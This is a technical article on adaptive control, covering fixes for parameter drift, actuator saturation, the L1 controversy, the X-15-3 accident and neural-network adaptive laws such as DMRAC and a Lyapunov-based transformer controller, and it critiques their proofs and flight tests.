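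A rich command does not by itself guarantee that an adaptive loop stays bounded under a disturbance. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) shows that, even with a rich command, convergence is slower when the errors are larger, and that in some regions the errors change arbitrarily slowly. This corrected a common belief that a rich command makes the loop converge exponentially from every starting point, which would have made it robust automatically.

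Too little excitation also explains bursting, in which a loop that has long behaved well suddenly oscillates and then settles again. For example, suppose a sampled plant's error is multiplied at each step by a − bθ, where θ is the adaptive gain. While the output stays at its set-point, the data contain almost no information about θ, and small disturbances make it drift. Eventually a − bθ falls below −1 and the output swings with growing amplitude. These swings provide the information the adaptive law needs to correct θ. The loop then settles, and θ can start to drift again. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) treats bursting, the unpredictable failures of the MIT rule and the Rohrs counterexample as failures that the field had to explain and remedy before anyone could trust the technology.

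### An input that can only push so hard

With its input limited to 1, the broom could not recover from beyond 1/3. With |u| ≤ 6 the point of no return moves to 2 because, whatever the controller does,

x' = 3x + u ≥ 3x − 6 = 3(x − 2)

and therefore x(t) − 2 ≥ (x(0) − 2)e^(3t). From 2.1, the state reaches at least 4 after one second and 42 after two.

This undermines the earlier bound. With an adaptation gain of 10, the proof showed that the tracking error stays below 1.58. If the reference model is at 1, the bound allows a state of 2.58, from which an actuator with this limit can't recover.

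Saturation also misleads the adaptive law. While the input is stuck at its limit, the error grows and the law keeps raising k, although a larger k no longer changes anything. The standard remedy is to calculate the part of the error that saturation causes and to leave it out of the adaptation. If Δu is the input that the plant received minus the input that the controller requested, let

e_Δ' = −2e_Δ + Δu

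k' = g(e − e_Δ)x

The difference e − e_Δ obeys the old error equation, so the old proof bounds both that difference and k, but not e_Δ. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the plant's state stays bounded from every starting point if the plant is open-loop stable, and otherwise only from starting points within a certain region. For the broom, that region can't extend past 2.

### Four changes to the adaptive law

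The main repairs for drift alter the adaptive law itself. All of them can be tried on the tracking broom of the previous section with a disturbance of at most D:

e' = −2e − (k − 5)x + d, with |d| ≤ D

Under the basic law k' = g e x, the function V = e²/2 + (k − 5)²/(2g) now has the derivative V' = −2e² + e d, which is guaranteed to be negative only when |e| exceeds D/2.

A dead zone stops the adaptation inside that band. The law is k' = g e x when |e| > δ and k' = 0 otherwise, with δ ≥ D/2. V falls outside the band and k stays constant inside it, so V cannot build up over repeated entries into the band. The designer has to know D to choose δ, and k no longer adapts to errors smaller than δ, even after the disturbance has gone.

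Ioannou and Kokotović proposed σ-modification, which adds a leak:

k' = g(e x − σk)

The leak pulls the gain towards zero in proportion to its size. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that such corrections correspond to regularisation in machine learning, where a penalty on large weights keeps them from growing. Ultimate boundedness follows in a few lines. The derivative of V is now

V' = −2e² + e d − σ(k − 5)k

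Two elementary inequalities remove the terms of unknown sign: e d ≤ e² + D²/4, and −(k − 5)k ≤ −(k − 5)²/2 + 25/2. Together they give

V' ≤ −e² − σ(k − 5)²/2 + M, where M = D²/4 + 25σ/2

The first two terms are at most −cV, with c the smaller of 2 and σg. So V' ≤ −cV + M, and

V(t) ≤ e^(−ct)V(0) + M/c

Since e²/2 is part of V, the error eventually stays below any number greater than √(2M/c), after a time that depends only on the loop's initial state. The error and the gain are both uniformly ultimately bounded. For D = 1, g = 10 and σ = 0.1, √(2M/c) is 1.73.

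But the leak also acts when there is no disturbance, and then it causes errors. With a steady command of 1 and the same settings, the broom settles at 1.34. With a command of zero, instead of coming upright it settles at a tilt of about 0.55 to one side, where k is exactly 3, the edge of stability. The leak keeps reducing k, and only a continued tilt offsets the reduction. Lowering σ to 0.01 cuts the error for a command of 1 from 34% to 5%, but it raises the guaranteed limit under disturbance from 1.73 to 2.74. A designer with a reasonable guess at the gain can let k leak towards that guess instead of zero, which reduces both the error and the limit.

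In 1987 Narendra and Annaswamy proposed e-modification, which scales the leak by the size of the error:

k' = g(e x − σ|e|k)

The leak vanishes when the error does, so zero error is possible again but not guaranteed. With a zero command, the broom now comes upright from a small tilt and k = 0. But the loop also has a stable resting point at a tilt of 0.3, and it settles there if it starts nearby.

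Projection uses the basic law but keeps the gain k within a preset range, such as 0 to 10. At either end, the law can move k inwards but not outwards. If k = 10 and the basic law would raise it further, holding k still adds −5e x to V'. Since e x is positive there, V falls faster than under the basic law. The same steps as for σ-modification then give an eventual error limit of √(25/g + D²/4), or 1.66 for g = 10 and D = 1. Without a disturbance, the error still tends to zero.

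| Repair | What the designer must supply | Tracking error without a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | a bound on the disturbance | can remain anywhere inside the dead zone |
| σ-modification | a leak rate | usually settles away from zero |
| e-modification | a leak rate | can reach zero, but may settle elsewhere |
| Projection | a range that contains the ideal gain | tends to zero |

Projection looks like the best trade-off of the four, provided that the range of allowed gains is right. If the broom's actuator loses 80% of its strength, the gain has to exceed 15 to stop the fall, so a controller limited to 10 lets the broom fall. But a range wide enough for every plausible fault may include gains that excite the neglected dynamics.

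All of this concerns disturbances of limited size. Neglected dynamics are harder to handle because their effect grows with the state. For the plant of Rohrs and colleagues, confining k_y to values between −10 and 0 would have stopped the drift well short of the edge of the stable range at −17. It would not on its own have ruled out the other mechanism, in which the gains never left that range. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues obtain robustness to neglected dynamics in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, for linear plants whose states can all be measured. Their argument is that a parameter is constant while it rests on the boundary of the projection set, so properties of linear systems apply during that time. Engineers also want a numerical margin, such as how much extra delay the loop tolerates. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT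 thesis, describes finding practically meaningful margins of this kind as a problem left open since the foundations were laid in the early 1980s, and offers a solution.

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control is designed to keep the tight error bound of a high adaptation gain g without the fast oscillation that such a gain brings. It adapts very fast and passes the resulting control signal through a low-pass filter before the signal reaches the plant. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presents the method as combining fast adaptation with guaranteed robustness. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, written by the method's proponents, describes its main contribution as decoupling adaptation from robustness, so that adaptation can be arbitrarily fast while the loop still tolerates a fixed amount of delay.

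The broom shows what the filter does. If adaptation is so fast that the estimate is practically exact, what remains is the ideal control signal seen through the filter:

u' = ω(2r − 5x − u)

where ω is the filter's bandwidth. With x' = 3x + u, the characteristic equation is λ² + (ω − 3)λ + 2ω = 0, and the loop is stable only if ω exceeds 3. A slower filter can't keep up with the fall. The method's usual sufficient condition uses the L1 norm, the total area under the absolute value of a system's response to a brief pulse, and for this broom it requires ω to be above about 5.7. A larger ω lets more fast oscillation through to the actuator.

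The critics include several founders of robust adaptive control. *L1-Adaptive Control* analyses a simple plant with measured states, taken from the proponents' own work, and finds that adding the filter to standard MRAC worsens both performance and robust stability. *What is L1 adaptive control* calls the published comparisons misleading and notes that adaptive control had used filters before. It also presents a filtered scheme that keeps ideal tracking and makes the trade-off between transient performance and robustness explicit.

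The critics have the better case on the theory. In the broom example, the designer still faces the trade-off, but now settles it by choosing the filter's bandwidth ω instead of g. That may still be a practical gain, since flight-control engineers already know how to choose a bandwidth. The method performed well in flight tests on a small unmanned aircraft, with neglected dynamics injected artificially in the style of the Rohrs example. These tests show that a well-tuned L1 controller can work, which is consistent with the critics' objection to the theory.

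### The crash of the X-15-3

The best-known accident involving an adaptive aircraft predates all of this theory. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Honeywell. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 went out of control near Mach 5 at 230,000 feet and later broke apart, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams.

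The MH-96 had a reference model but no Lyapunov function. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how it worked. The controller fed the error in each rotation rate back through a variable gain. To set the gain, it filtered its output around 0.5 Hz, where instability was expected to appear, and compared the amplitude with a fixed threshold. It lowered the gain when the amplitude was above the threshold and raised it when the amplitude was below. The aircraft therefore always flew with gains close to the highest at which it would remain stable. Pilots rated it at least as good as the other two X-15s, especially during re-entry.

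Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its controller. They had no recorded data from the flight and took the sequence of events from the radio transcript. An electrical disturbance degraded control at 85,000 feet during the climb. The heading began to drift and was 15 degrees off at the peak of 266,000 feet. The aircraft then entered a spin. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, in an inverted dive at Mach 4.7. During the dive, the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet.

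To represent the electrical disturbance, the simulation removed 80% of the right-hand control surface's effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft then drifted to about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spin, with a limit cycle in the adaptive gain. Unlike in the real flight, the planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was not excessive and the aircraft never recovered from its spin. With the MH-96 replaced by a modern adaptive controller, which has a stability proof and leaves the effect of saturation out of its adaptation, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed the manoeuvre. A later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), used a version that also schedules its gains across the flight.

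Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, interpret the accident as a failure of the whole system. Their analysis, based on reconstructed flight data and their own simulation of the MH-96, emphasises failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected both the vehicle's motion and the pilot's decisions. Oversights in the design of the cockpit interface made these problems worse.

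Both accounts describe an electrical fault, after which the adaptive controller behaved abnormally, but they differ on why the aircraft began to spin. Dydek and colleagues explain the spin by a sudden loss of control effectiveness alone. Orr and colleagues consider the pilot's decisions essential to the explanation, and say those decisions depended on faulty instruments and a poor interface.

The second account of the cause seems safer to rely on. Dydek and colleagues assumed an 80% loss to represent the electrical fault, and reproducing most of the events with it shows only that such a loss could have caused them. Their claim that a modern controller would have flown all 200 flights without incident is much broader than one simulated fault can support, and no adaptive law can correct a misleading cockpit instrument. Their simulation is better evidence for the narrower claim that a gain rule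 based on detecting oscillation can fail after a large fault from which a Lyapunov-based law recovers.

### The cost of starting from nothing

All the repairs require the designer to know a bound on the disturbance or a range for the gain. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study a controller that begins with almost no such knowledge. The plant is linear and sampled, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, with A and B unknown. The controller has no stabilising policy to start from, no simulator and no resets. They prove that for any algorithm there is a plant on which it incurs an initial control cost that grows exponentially with the size of the system, even without disturbances.

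The hard case is x_{t+1} = Ax_t + u_t, where A is a large matrix of random numbers. A controller that knew A would choose u_t = −Ax_t and bring the state to zero in one step. Without that knowledge, a controller learns how A acts only on the directions that the state and inputs have already taken. At each step, A sends part of the state in a new, random direction, which the controller can't predict and so can't cancel. With high probability, the squared length of this part at least doubles at every step, for a number of steps equal to one eighth of the state's dimension. In 800 dimensions, a state that starts at length 1 is therefore longer than 10¹⁴ after 100 steps.

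This uncertainty is matched, since u_t acts on every component of the state and could cancel Ax_t exactly. So the matching condition of MRAC does not by itself prevent the exponential cost. For the same random matrix in continuous time, x' = Ax + u, with a full matrix of adaptive gains and a reference model resting at zero, the Lyapunov argument of the previous section applies unchanged. With 800 states and an adaptation gain of about 35,000, it gives a bound of about 1.4 on the length of the state.

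The two results do not conflict, because the continuous controller measures and corrects without delay. In the sampled case, the uncontrolled state grows about sixfold between measurements, and an adaptive law can't react during that time. The MRAC bound therefore depends on sampling that is fast compared with the plant, and on an actuator and neglected dynamics that can tolerate an adaptation gain of 35,000.

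Prior structure also helps by reducing how much there is to learn. An aircraft's adaptive controller typically uses equations of known form and adjusts a modest number of parameters around a baseline controller, whereas the random matrix has 640,000 unknown entries. If a stabilising controller is available at the start, the exponential term disappears from the known upper bounds.

Chen and Hazan also give an efficient algorithm that nearly matches their lower bound. It first identifies the plant by injecting inputs so large that their effects dominate all others, then computes a stabilising controller and waits for the state to decay. The inputs are exponentially large in the size of the system, and it is an open question whether smaller ones would work. The broom's actuator, limited to |u| ≤ 6, could not deliver such inputs, and a state pushed beyond 2 would never return.

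## Deep networks inside the adaptive law

The adaptive laws described so far need a list of known functions φ(x) whose weighted sum reproduces the unknown effect. An engineer may have such a list for a simple robot arm, but is unlikely to have one for the airflow around a broken propeller. A deep network can learn these functions from data, but most of its weights affect its output nonlinearly, which leaves terms in the Lyapunov proof that the adaptive law can't cancel. One solution is to adapt only the last layer in real time and train the rest slowly in the background. Another is to adapt every weight at once and treat the remaining terms as a disturbance.

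### Linear in the adapted weights

Give the broom an unknown extra push f(x), and suppose the designer knows its coefficient of 3:

x' = 3x + u + f(x)

The controller subtracts an estimate f̂ of this push:

u = −5x + 2r − f̂(x)

With the same reference model as before, the tracking error obeys

e' = −2e + f(x) − f̂(x)

When f and f̂ are weighted sums of the same known functions φ(x), their difference is the measured signal φ(x) multiplied by the unknown error in the weights. The earlier law ŵ' = gφ(x)e cancels the term that this difference adds to V'.

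Now let the estimate come from a very small neural network with an outer weight v and an inner weight s:

f̂(x) = v tanh(sx)

Even if f has exactly this form, with ideal weights v* and s*, the difference v* tanh(s*x) − v tanh(sx) does not split into a measured signal and a constant error, because the unknown s* is inside the hyperbolic tangent. No adaptive law that uses only measured signals can cancel this difference exactly.

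In 1992, Robert Sanner and Jean-Jacques Slotine avoided the problem with networks whose hidden units are fixed Gaussian bumps:

φ_i(x) = exp(−(x − c_i)²/(2h²))

The designer sets the centres c_i and the width h, and the adaptive law changes only the heights of the bumps. The output depends linearly on these heights. Nine bumps half a unit apart cover tilts of the broom from −2 to 2, but a grid with nine positions for each of six states needs 9⁶ bumps, or about 530,000. Far from the grid, every bump is practically zero, so the network makes almost no correction there.

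A sum of bumps rarely matches f exactly, so we usually assume that f(x) = wᵀφ(x) + ε(x), where |ε(x)| ≤ ε̄ for every x in a compact set, here an interval such as |x| ≤ 2. The leftover ε acts like the disturbance in the previous section, so V falls whenever |e| exceeds ε̄/2, and projection stops the weights from drifting.

Later work placed the basis functions where the data are. In Gaussian-process MRAC, the model predicts f at a new state from earlier data, relying most on data from similar states. Joshi and Chowdhary point out that such a model can change its structure as well as its weights. They still call it shallow because it does not build complex features out of simpler ones.

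In the 1990s, Frank Lewis took on the harder case of a network with one hidden layer whose inner weights also adapt. He approximated the effect of those weights with a Taylor series and proved uniform ultimate boundedness. But for two decades, most adaptive controllers with guarantees used networks no deeper than this.

### How DMRAC works

Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control (DMRAC), which Joshi and Chowdhary introduced in 2019, keeps the linear structure by cutting a deep network in two. The inner layers turn the state into a list of features Φ(x), and the last layer forms their weighted sum:

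f̂(x) = WᵀΦ(x)

As in the broom example above, the control law combines feedback from the state with a term for the command and subtracts the network's correction.

While the inner layers stay fixed, Φ is a list of known functions, so the last layer can use the ordinary adaptive law, W' = ΓΦ(x)eᵀPb, with projection to keep W within a preset size. (The 2019 paper omits the input vector b, which the law requires and the later stochastic version includes.) This fast loop responds to the tracking error at every control step.

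The inner layers learn by ordinary supervised training, which needs pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Nobody can measure f(x) directly, so the controller uses its current estimate as the label and records the pair (x, WᵀΦ(x)). Joshi and Chowdhary justify this by noting that the estimate approaches the true value at the current state as the tracking error goes to zero.

During the learning transient, however, the labels can be badly wrong. Rearranging the broom's error equation gives

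f(x) − f̂(x) = e' + 2e

When the error peaks at 0.5, e' is zero and the label is off by 1. A label recorded at that moment stays in the training data until a newer one replaces it.

The controller does not store every pair. A plant that hovers for a minute produces thousands of nearly identical states, and training on these would make the network forget everything else. DMRAC therefore compares the features of a new state with those already in its buffer and stores the pair only if

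‖Φ(x_new) − Φ(x_stored)‖² / ‖Φ(x_new)‖ ≥ ζ

for a chosen threshold ζ. When the buffer is full, the algorithm deletes the old entry whose removal leaves the most varied set. Once there are enough pairs, it draws a random batch, trains the whole network on it by gradient descent and passes the new inner layers to the controller. The fast loop then continues with new features.

In their simulation of a quadrotor in a crosswind, Joshi and Chowdhary used hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons, a threshold of 0.2 and a buffer of 250 pairs. DMRAC tracked the commands more closely than ordinary MRAC. After training, the quadrotor also followed a circular path well with all the network's weights frozen. The weights in ordinary MRAC follow the current error instead of retaining what was learned, so the controller has to adapt again when an old condition returns.

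The paper supports this claim of memory with a theorem about how many independent samples are enough for a given accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.1, that number is about 44 million for the 200 × 100 weights between the hidden layers alone, at 32 bits each, while the buffer holds 250. The frozen flight is therefore better evidence of memory than the theorem.

### Learning from stored data

DMRAC's buffer comes from concurrent learning, a method that Chowdhary and Eric Johnson developed for adaptive control. It also stores selected moments, but uses them to correct the adaptive law directly. To see why this helps, suppose the unknown push on the broom is f(x) = w₁ + w₂x. If the broom stays at x = 1, the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. A moment stored on the way there, at x = 0.5, gives a second equation, and the two equations determine both weights.

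The law adds the prediction errors at the stored moments to the usual term:

ŵ' = gφ(x)e + g k_c Σ φ(x_i)(f_i − ŵᵀφ(x_i))

Here f_i is the measured push at stored moment i and k_c sets the strength of the added term. With exact data, the weights converge if the matrix Σφ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ is invertible. For the two moments above it is

[2 1.5; 1.5 1.25]

with a determinant of 0.25, so the condition holds. Its smaller eigenvalue is only about 0.08, however, so one combination of the weights converges slowly. Patil describes the stored data as retained curvature: the plant does not have to keep moving to make the loss curve upwards in every direction, because the old measurements still do so.

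The method needs the values f_i. For the broom, f_i = x_i' − 3x_i − u_i, so computing f_i requires the state's rate of change, x_i'. Differentiating a noisy measurement amplifies the noise, and estimating the derivative with a filter introduces a lag. DMRAC avoids the derivative by using its own estimates of f_i as labels, so the labels contain any errors in those estimates.

### Testing the boundedness theorem

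Joshi and Chowdhary's theorem covers the whole loop, including the changes of features. It states that the tracking error and the error in the last-layer weights stay bounded for every set of features that the inner layers can supply. The tracking error eventually enters a region of radius

2λ_max(P)ε̄/λ_min(Q)

where the two λs are the largest eigenvalue of P and the smallest of Q. For the broom this is ε̄/2, as before. But ε̄ now has two parts. One is the network's approximation error, which a larger network can reduce. The other is the largest change in output that new features could cause with the same last-layer weights, and a larger network does not necessarily reduce that.

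The proof has two gaps. It uses the approximation bound, which holds only on a compact set, without showing that the state stays in that set. It also keeps the same ideal weights W* when the features change, although different features generally need different weights.

An example shows how much the gaps matter. Let the unknown push be f(x) = x³/2. Suppose the network can match it to within 0.1 wherever |x| ≤ 2, the norm of its feature vector never exceeds 1, and projection keeps the norm of W at most 10. Assume the ideal weights also meet this limit.

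These limits already imply a bound on the error e, even if the weights are random or the adaptive law has the wrong sign. As long as |x| ≤ 2, the network's estimate differs from f by at most 20.1, because W and W* differ by at most 20 and the approximation error adds at most 0.1. The stable error equation then keeps |e| below about 10 if it starts there. This bound is useless, because a state 10 away from the reference is far outside the interval |x| ≤ 2 that the calculation assumes.

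Outside that interval, the network can fail completely, because its output cannot exceed 10 while the cubic push has no limit. With a command of zero, once the broom's tilt passes about 3.2, it keeps growing even with the network's output opposing it at full strength. An actuator that is too weak has the same problem.

If the true f were bounded everywhere by F, the error would stay bounded from every starting point, and the bound would fall to (F + 10)/2 as the initial error died away. The baseline feedback would then guarantee boundedness, and the adaptive law would only reduce the error. If f grows quickly, boundedness depends on keeping the state near the region where the network works.

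The Lyapunov function can close the first gap. The weight term in V is never larger than 20²/(2g), or 200/g, and V can rise only while |e| is below 0.05. If the error starts at zero, then for as long as the state remains in the interval,

e² ≤ 0.05² + 400/g

Suppose the command keeps the reference model within 1 of upright. With an adaptation gain g of 500, the error stays below 0.9, so the state stays below 1.9. To leave the interval, the state would have to pass through values between 1.9 and 2, which the bound rules out. The approximation therefore remains valid, and the argument is no longer circular. With a gain of 100, the error bound is 2 and the argument fails, although the loop might still stay bounded.

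To see the second gap, suppose retraining only swaps two features, so the ideal weights change from (3, 0) to (0, 3). A controller that had exactly the right weights now has the wrong ones, and V jumps by 9/g even though the broom has not moved. If such jumps came in quick succession, each could increase the tracking error before the effect of the previous one had died away.

A minimum time between feature updates prevents this. Projection limits each jump to 200/g, and the term −2e² removes energy from the tracking error between jumps. With at least half a second between updates, the largest possible error is about 1.5 times what it would be with fixed features. For the broom, a gain of about 900 would then keep the state within the interval, provided every new set of features meets the same limits.

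DMRAC's theorem can therefore probably be completed, at least for plants that satisfy such conditions. The designer would need numbers for the region, the approximation error, the ideal weights and the time between updates. Joshi and Chowdhary do not give them for their quadrotor, so their result supports the design of the fast loop but does not certify the complete controller.

### A rotor blade that breaks in flight

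In *Asynchronous Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control*, Joshi, Virdi and Chowdhary (2020) tested the method on a Parrot Mambo, a small commercial quadcopter. The drone's processor was too weak to train a deep network, so it updated only the last layer, 200 times a second. A computer on the ground received the flight data over Bluetooth, trained the inner layers and sent them back whenever they were ready. The drone could therefore keep updating the last layer during long gaps in communication.

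In the hardest test, the drone hovered one metre above the ground with a chipped rotor blade, and centrifugal force broke the blade during the flight. The team compared DMRAC with a shallow MRAC controller and with PID, the standard controller that combines the error, its integral and its rate of change.

| Controller | Flights | Kept control |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 2 | 0 |
| Shallow MRAC | 8 | 4 |
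| DMRAC | 8 | 8 |

Both PID flights ended in violent oscillation and a crash. In the four MRAC failures, the drone either crashed or tracked badly. In the flights MRAC completed, the drone still followed its reference less closely than it did under DMRAC.

This is impressive for a controller with a deep network in its fastest loop, but there were few flights. If MRAC and DMRAC were equally reliable, all four failures would occur under MRAC by chance about 4% of the time. DMRAC's eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 30%, at 95% confidence. The breaks were also uncontrolled, so the controllers did not all face the same fault at the same moment.

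MRAC failed in half its flights even though it has a boundedness theorem. A broken blade can violate the theorem's assumptions, so these failures do not refute it. Losing part of a blade changes how strongly a motor acts on the drone, but the theory assumes that the input matrix is known. The remaining motors may also reach their limits. DMRAC's theorem makes the same assumptions, so its eight successful flights are evidence for the controller rather than for the proof. The most likely explanation for them is that DMRAC's features fitted the damaged drone better.

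Joshi and colleagues did not test a deep reinforcement learner, so their flight tests can't show whether DMRAC is safer. A policy trained in simulation with many kinds of rotor damage might have done as well, or might have failed on damage unlike any in its training.

In another test, the team flew the drone in a strong wind with a piece of cloth hung underneath, which flapped and pulled the drone unpredictably. PID failed early. Both adaptive controllers remained stable, and DMRAC had smaller errors. The team ran this test three times and reported each controller's best run, so the results are little help in judging how often each one fails.

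The experiments also tested whether training in one setting helps in another. A network trained on figure-eight flights in calm air adapted faster when the drone flew the same pattern in wind, and weights trained on a simulated drone were a better starting point for the real one than random weights. This may be the most useful benefit of the deep layers for a machine that cannot tolerate a long learning transient.

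### Random features and excitation

A later version, *Stochastic Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2021), replaces the inner layers with a Bayesian network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The controller draws its features from this network. This discourages overfitting and shows how uncertain the network is. In simulations of wing rock, a rolling oscillation of slender-winged aircraft, the controller oscillated less than DMRAC and gave smoother estimates.

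The paper also claims that the randomness creates persistent excitation by itself, so that the last-layer weights approach their ideal values. But its proof shows only that the random features vary in every direction. For the weights to converge, the measurements must carry information about the plant. If the broom stays at x = 1 and two features both average 1 there, the measurements reveal only the sum of the two features' ideal weights, however much noise the controller adds to the features.

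Some of that noise does reach the actuator and shake the plant, which may provide a little real excitation. But the smoother weights in the simulation may have a simpler explanation, because a Bayesian prior also acts as a regulariser. Patil points out that, in adaptive control generally, regularisation can make the weights settle without making the data more informative.

This version states that the features do not switch arbitrarily fast, which addresses part of the earlier gap. But it still uses one set of ideal weights and now asserts that the state almost surely stays in the compact set. Gaussian noise that never fades will eventually push the state out of any such set, as it did with the noisy broom.

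### Adapting every layer

In 2022, Omkar Sudhir Patil, Warren Dixon and colleagues used a Lyapunov analysis to derive update laws for both the inner and outer weights of a deep network. All the weights change continuously, so the features don't change suddenly and the proof can use one fixed set of ideal weights throughout. The controller also needs no training labels. The difficulty is that the network's output is not linear in the inner weights, a problem Lewis also faced with a single hidden layer.

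The solution is to expand the network around its current weights. Let θ be the list of all the weights, with θ* the ideal list and θ̂ the current one. Then

f̂(x, θ*) − f̂(x, θ̂) = J(x, θ̂)(θ* − θ̂) + R

The Jacobian J contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The controller can calculate J, so J can replace the known functions φ(x). The remainder R is the error of the linear approximation.

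For the two-weight network v tanh(sx), the Jacobian is

J = [tanh(sx), vx(1 − tanh²(sx))]

The adaptive law θ̂' = gJᵀe then cancels the linear part, and the same calculation as before leaves

V' = −2e² + e(R + ε)

The remainder R now acts as an additional disturbance. At x = 1, with current weights v = 1 and s = 1 and ideal weights of 1.2 and 1.3, the network's output is too low by 0.272. The linear term gives 0.278, so R is about 2% of the difference. If the ideal weights are 2 and 3 instead, the output is too low by 1.23 and the linear term gives 1.60, so R is about 30% of the difference. For a smooth network at a given state, R is at most a constant times the squared length of the weight error, and the constant is larger for larger states.

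The linear term can also be zero. If v and s both start at zero, both entries of J are zero, so neither weight ever changes, however large the tracking error becomes, and the whole difference is in R. Random initial weights avoid this problem, but the proof shows only that the error stays bounded if the feedback is strong enough to overcome R, not that the network will learn the right function.

### Physics in the network, and a sign function

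Hart, Makumi and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Based Physics-Informed Deep Neural Networks with Skew Symmetry Considerations*, give a particularly complete version of this proof, for machines such as robot arms. Their controller uses separate networks for inertia, for the forces that come from motion in a rotating frame, for gravity and for friction. Physics links the first two of these. If M is the inertia matrix and C the matrix for the rotating-frame forces, then

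ξᵀ(M' − 2C)ξ = 0

for every vector ξ. The adaptive law penalises the networks when their estimates violate this relation.

The proof begins with a compact set in which the network approximation holds and a smaller set of starting points inside it. It then requires feedback gains large enough to make V decrease throughout the compact set. A trajectory that starts in the smaller set can't reach the edge of the larger one, by the same argument that showed that the broom stays within 2.

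Hart and colleagues also prove that the tracking error goes to zero, which is stronger than ultimate boundedness. To get this result, they add a sign function to the controller. For the broom, the extra term would be −k_s sgn(e), a push of constant strength k_s against the error. V' then contains −k_s|e|, which outweighs e(R + ε) if k_s is larger than the largest possible remainder and approximation error combined.

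The drawback is that the input jumps whenever the error changes sign. A real actuator cannot switch infinitely fast, and a controller that samples ten times a second would keep overshooting zero. The required sign gain may also be very large, because it grows with the square of the permitted weight size. In the simulation, the sign gains were only 0.3 to 0.5. Each network had well over a hundred weights, initialized randomly between −1 and 1, so these gains meet the theorem's conditions only if the constants in the remainder bound are tiny.

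The test was a 50-second simulation of a two-link robot arm with measurement noise. The error in the estimated forces was 19.87% smaller than with a similar controller without the symmetry penalty. The tracking error was nearly the same, at 0.0195 radians against 0.0194 for the simpler controller. Hart and colleagues expected this because they gave both controllers the same feedback gains.

### A transformer in the loop

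Dixon's group extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, and then to the transformer, the architecture used in modern language models. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that takes in the last 20 measurements of the state, the desired path and the tracking error, and estimates the unknown dynamics and the effects of random noise. The network starts untrained, with small random weights, and the adaptive law changes every layer during flight.

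They flew it on a Freefly Astro, a quadrotor with a maximum take-off weight of 8.7 kg. The quadrotor followed a figure of eight 15 metres long and 6 metres wide for 240 seconds. The error peaked at about 1.5 metres near the start and settled to between 0.1 and 0.3 metres after ten seconds. Its root-mean-square value over the flight was 0.2175 metres.

The transformer learned from nothing in the air without crashing the aircraft, but a standard autopilot handled the fast, unstable attitude dynamics and kept the aircraft upright. The network sent the autopilot velocity commands about 20 times a second, and the software limited these to 1.8 metres a second. No flight tested the controller with the adaptation switched off, and its ordinary feedback from the tracking error might have followed this slow path fairly well alone.

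The theorem is weaker than its deterministic counterparts because it bounds the error only with a certain probability. It also assumes that the designer knows the input matrix and that the inputs can push every component of the state independently. A quadrotor doesn't satisfy the second assumption because it has to tilt before it can move sideways.

In any case, the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. Its leak rate was 10⁻⁶, which limits the decay rate in the proof to half that value. With the other reported settings, the gain condition then holds only if the constant in the remainder bound is below about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is implausible for a transformer with about 40,000 weights (by the paper's formula). Gain conditions in such proofs are usually very conservative, so failing this one does not make the flight unsafe, but the theorem did not guarantee the flight's success.

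Two steps in the proof also need repair. First, it treats the network as smooth, but the network uses rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. If a weight has to cross that kink, the remainder shrinks only in proportion to the weight error, not to its square, so the bound on R fails. Second, the theorem states that, with the given probability, the error will stay within a fixed limit for all later time. If the noise never fades, this can be guaranteed only for a finite flight.

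### Learning from whole trajectories

All these laws update the weights using the error at a single moment or, in concurrent learning, at a set of stored moments. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is trained on trajectories instead. The network gives the state's rate of change, a numerical solver integrates this to predict a trajectory, and training reduces the gap between the predicted and measured trajectories. This requires no estimate of the state's derivative. But each weight affects the prediction through the entire solution, so the gradient is no longer a known signal times a weight error.

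Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, shows how to recover that form. For a trajectory over a short window, the negative gradient of the loss is

H(θ* − θ̂) + η

where H is a matrix that never pushes the weights away from their ideal values. The perturbation η contains the higher-order terms and the approximation error, and its bound grows with the length of the window. A Lyapunov function for the weight error then works as long as the window is short enough. In one simulation, doubling the window from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds made the error 3.7 times as large.

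The resulting method, NODE-CL, stores short pieces of trajectory and keeps replaying them. Patil compared it with a concurrent-learning law for neural networks on four simulated machines, using networks of 73 to 162 weights and 60 seconds of data. The table gives the learned model's median error in predicting the state one second ahead, divided by the state's standard deviation. In the noisy runs, the velocity measurements include a small random error.

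| Machine | Before learning | Concurrent learning, clean | Concurrent learning, noisy | NODE-CL, clean | NODE-CL, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.16 | 0.195 | 1.642 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Cart and pole | 2.08 | 0.251 | 1.984 | 0.381 | 0.302 |
| Two-joint reaching arm | 1.71 | 0.064 | 0.215 | 0.069 | 0.075 |
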